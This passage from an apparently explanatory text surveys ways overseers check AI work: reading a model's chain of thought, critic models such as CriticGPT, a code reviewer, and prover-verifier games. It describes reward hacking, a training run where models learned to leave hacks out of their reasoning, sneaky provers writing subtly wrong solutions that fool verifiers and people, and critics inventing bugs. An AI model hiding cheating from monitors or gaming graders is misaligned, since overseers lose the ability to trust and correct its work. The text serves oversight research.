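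That extra option made the training less effective. Players who could ask for the move improved by 30 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for those who got only the automatic tips, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the players who asked for moves knew they were relying on the app too much, but asked more often as the weeks went on. The grandmasters could not ask for moves, and had to commit to their own in every puzzle before they saw AlphaZero's.

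## What overseers learn from a model's reasoning and from AI critics

The grandmasters could learn only from AlphaZero's moves, because AlphaZero can't put its ideas into words. A language model can, which matters to an overseer who has thousands of pieces of AI work to judge and can't spend a month on each, as two researchers did on Claude's attack on AES. The overseer can read the model's reasoning, ask another model to criticise the work, or use a model trained to write checkable solutions. All three kinds of help are machine-written text, which may be incomplete or wrong.

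### Reading the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI discovered several reward hacks by using a second model, called a monitor, to read the chain of thought of a model working on coding tasks. The monitor was much better at catching the hacks when it had access to this reasoning than when it had only the model's actions.

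A model's reasoning helps reviewers because a trick and an honest repair can look alike in code. Suppose a model changes a function so that it returns 7 for one input. There may be a good reason for the exception, but a reviewer would have to study the program to find out. If the model wrote that the test expects 7 and that working out the general case is too much trouble, the reviewer can tell at once that the change is a trick. Reading the reasoning therefore helps most with noticing exploits, and sometimes helps explain them too.

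In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call monitoring a model's chain of thought promising but imperfect, since some misbehaviour still goes unnoticed. They warn that the approach may be fragile and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

### Google's accidental penalty

A small training run at Google shows one way to make a model's written reasoning less useful to overseers. A penalty meant to discourage reward hacking was accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. The run did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The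 share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

The table combines these figures, starting from 100 hacks. The results are approximate because they depend on the assumption that the number of hacks rose by the same 26 per cent as the associated features.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
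| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this estimate, silent hacks became about four times as common. Hacks that the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth, while hacking-related words fell by 61 per cent, so the model may have been discussing the hacks more briefly or in other terms. An overseer who tracked only those words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

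For example, suppose a successful hack earns 1 point and the grader deducts 2 points whenever it notices one. If the grader notices 80 per cent of the hacks mentioned in the model's reasoning, these earn 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6 points on average. If it notices only 30 per cent of the hacks not mentioned there, those earn 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 points on average. Failing without hacking earns 0 points, so training would favour hacking without mentioning it.

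In a comparable run after Google removed the penalty's access to the reasoning, the use of hacking-related words stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall, although it comes from an analysis of existing runs rather than a planned experiment. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

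If a model's reasoning reveals a gap in the grader, developers can still close it, as Meituan's team did after it found LongCat's tricks. That removes the reward for the hack without rewarding the model for leaving the hack out of its reasoning.

### Will the reasoning stay informative?

Even without such a penalty, a model might learn to leave things out of its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to control their reasoning. This is reassuring because a model without that ability will find it hard to hide anything from a monitor. But Cheng pointed out in October that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this ability than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for it did not yet exist.

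The ability may also be growing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models can both increase it. OpenAI also measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, since a monitor can't read steps that a model never writes down. Models that were better at predicting text in their initial training were also better at this, and some architecture changes also helped. Both measures are imperfect guides to how well a monitor would do, but OpenAI concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

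Britain's AI Security Institute has found similar trends while testing leading models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that make AI agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Developers may be able to reverse some of this. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They measure this with mutual information, which is high when the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict. Mutual information is the average, over many cases, of the PMI between the reasoning and the output. PMI is the same measure that linked SNLI's trigger words to labels.

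This training doesn't use a monitor, so the model has none to learn to fool. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, in one case because earlier training had penalised the model for what a monitor found. Monitoring improved for all three. The training also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. In principle, it could teach models to encode information about their output in a way that people can't read, but the gains for monitors suggest that this was not the main effect.

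### Critics that point out errors

A model's reasoning is less useful for catching unintentional mistakes, because it can't mention an error the model hasn't detected. A second model can look for these errors instead. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw critiques written by a model.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) extended this to code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the code, and training rewarded CriticGPT for the kind of critique they preferred.

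Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Planting bugs helped because contractors agreed more when they could compare the critiques with a description of a known bug.

In one example, a function should open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". It checks whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir", so it would also open a file in a folder called "/safedir-private". CriticGPT flagged that similar folder names could get past the check. In the same critique, it also flagged that the function opens files only for reading, though the task needed nothing more. A reviewer who doesn't know the programming language well has to decide which of the two criticisms to take seriously.

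CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors who wrote critiques without help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience in the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors writing shorter reviews, and also to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. Another test used bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and a person had already caught. In that test, other contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them.

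| Comparison | First one preferred |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT or a person alone | 62.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT or a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7% |

Each figure would be 50 per cent if there were no difference. The published margins of error correspond to a 95 per cent interval of about 56 to 65 per cent for people with CriticGPT, so CriticGPT made a real but moderate difference to how their critiques were rated. The figures measure preferences, not the share of bugs found. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) blurs this distinction with the claim that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time".

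The critics also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. CriticGPT did this less than ChatGPT. People who started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it did this less than CriticGPT alone, and their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's. They often deleted comments but less often added their own, so they mainly filtered CriticGPT's critiques.

Some of the invented bugs come from trying to find everything. CriticGPT generated 28 possible critiques of each piece of code and chose the one with the highest

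predicted rating + λ × number of comments

where λ is a number that the researchers set. Raising λ produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and contain more false ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would help reviewers most.

They also ran the critic on answers to ordinary ChatGPT requests that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24 per cent of cases agreed that it had a serious fault. Second reviewers who saw "flawless" answers without critiques found serious faults in only 6 per cent. Most of these tasks did not involve code, so the critic was useful outside the field it had trained on. But part of the difference must come from selection, since the 24 per cent includes only answers that the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have accepted wrong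 criticisms.

### A code reviewer in daily use

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI later built for everyday programming. CriticGPT saw only a short piece of code, whereas the new reviewer can read the whole project and run the code. In tests with GPT-5, this access helped the reviewer find a greater number of serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

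Programmers stop reading a reviewer that is often wrong, so Trębacz and colleagues accepted that it would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. They wanted it to make the comments with the highest value of

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. Let *p* be the probability that the comment is right. If catching a real bug saves an hour, the comment is worth making when 60*p* − 5 − 10(1 − *p*) > 0, or when *p* is above about 21 per cent. If catching the bug saves only ten minutes, *p* has to be above 75 per cent. A reviewer that follows this rule should therefore mention a serious problem even when it is unsure, but leave out a minor one unless it is fairly confident.

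By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36 per cent of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed their code in response to 46 per cent of these comments, compared with 53 per cent of its comments on human-written changes.

These figures are only a rough guide to accuracy, because an author may ignore a correct comment or change the code because of a wrong one, especially if an AI makes the change. They also don't cover bugs that the reviewer missed. To study those, Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on bugs that people had already confirmed. It found a large share of the serious ones using much less computation than it takes to write the code. But when they reduced its computation further, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on code written by people.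 The test leaves out any bug that nobody has noticed.

The reviewer and Codex use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots, as lean4lean and Lean's official kernel did. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks, but have no direct way to measure this. They also warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

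Developers can also train the original model to write solutions that are easier to check, instead of adding a critic. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this on primary-school maths problems. For comparison, they first rewarded a model only for correct answers. It got better at the problems, but it began solving each one in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible.

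The researchers then trained two models against each other. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier, trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computation, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover is trained to convince the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role.

1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions whose answers the researchers know.
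2. The prover practises both roles. For each solution, the researchers take the verifier's score and subtract the average score of the other attempts at the same problem in that role. Call the result *V*′. A solution with a *V*′ of zero or less earns −1. One with a higher *V*′ earns *V*′ if it suits the role, and −*V*′ if it doesn't.
3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the verifier's training data, and both models start the next round from their original state.

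A trick that fools the verifier in one round therefore becomes a training example in the next, as in the arms race between KataGo and its adversary. Here the defence got stronger, and new sneaky provers needed more and more training to get past the verifier. With a verifier ten times larger, they found no way past it after the first round. But these attacks lasted at most 8,000 training steps, and the problems were much simpler than Go.

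When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very weak verifier may be unable to check the work at all, while a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They can't rule out that better settings would have helped in both cases.

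The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model rewarded only for correctness as on less optimised ones. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds, and eventually as well as they had judged the original model's. Although these people had taken no part in the training, solutions that were clearer to a small model were also clearer to them. People with more time might benefit less.

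The helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as the model rewarded purely for correctness. If the original model had solved 60 problems out of 100 and the correctness-only model 90, the helpful prover would have solved about 75. Researchers call this shortfall a legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid this tax by using two models. They train a solver only to be correct, then train a translator to turn its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested something similar, partly because training a model's reasoning to look good might teach it to hide its intentions, the same danger as in Google's accidental penalty. With a translator, developers can leave the original reasoning alone. Overseers still need that reasoning to discover cheating, because the translation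 can show that an answer is right but may not reveal how the solver reached it.

### Explanations that persuade without being true

An explanation that makes people more confident can do harm if it is false. Kirchner and colleagues showed this with a small model as the verifier. In early rounds, when they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answers were correct, its accuracy eventually fell below 20 per cent.

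The sneaky prover's solutions also became more subtle. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then gave 5 × 9 as 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, giving Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and the father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic would miss the mistake.

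People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions during training, although they still labelled a fairly high share correctly. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result came from a pilot study with design flaws, so it is weaker evidence than their results for the helpful prover. If it holds, training that makes honest solutions easier to check can also produce dishonest ones that are harder to catch.

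An overseer's overall accuracy can hide an increase in the number of wrong answers they accept. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time, and an overseer accepts 95 per cent of its correct solutions and 20 per cent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, the overseer accepts two wrong ones. If the wrong solutions become more persuasive and the overseer accepts 60 per cent of them, that number triples to six, but overall accuracy falls only from 93.5 to 89.5 per cent. Tests of explanations therefore need to report how often people accept wrong answers.

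Critics can also persuade a reviewer that good work is bad. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes made mistakes after reading about bugs that CriticGPT had invented. Preference ratings may not reveal this problem, since a reviewer who believes an invented bug is real may also prefer the critique that contains it.

McAleese and colleagues ran one test in which the right answer was known. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Seeing an early critic's critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers suspect the critic was at a disadvantage because they had generated many solutions to find a correct one but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique. An overseer could face the same imbalance when using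 a brief critique to assess the result of a long search.

A good defence is to test an answer without relying on its explanation, just as new cases can test an auditing agent's description of a fault. In the ages problem, a reader can work backwards from the answer. If the father is 75, then Shawna is 15 and Aliya is 5, but the problem gives Aliya's age as 3.
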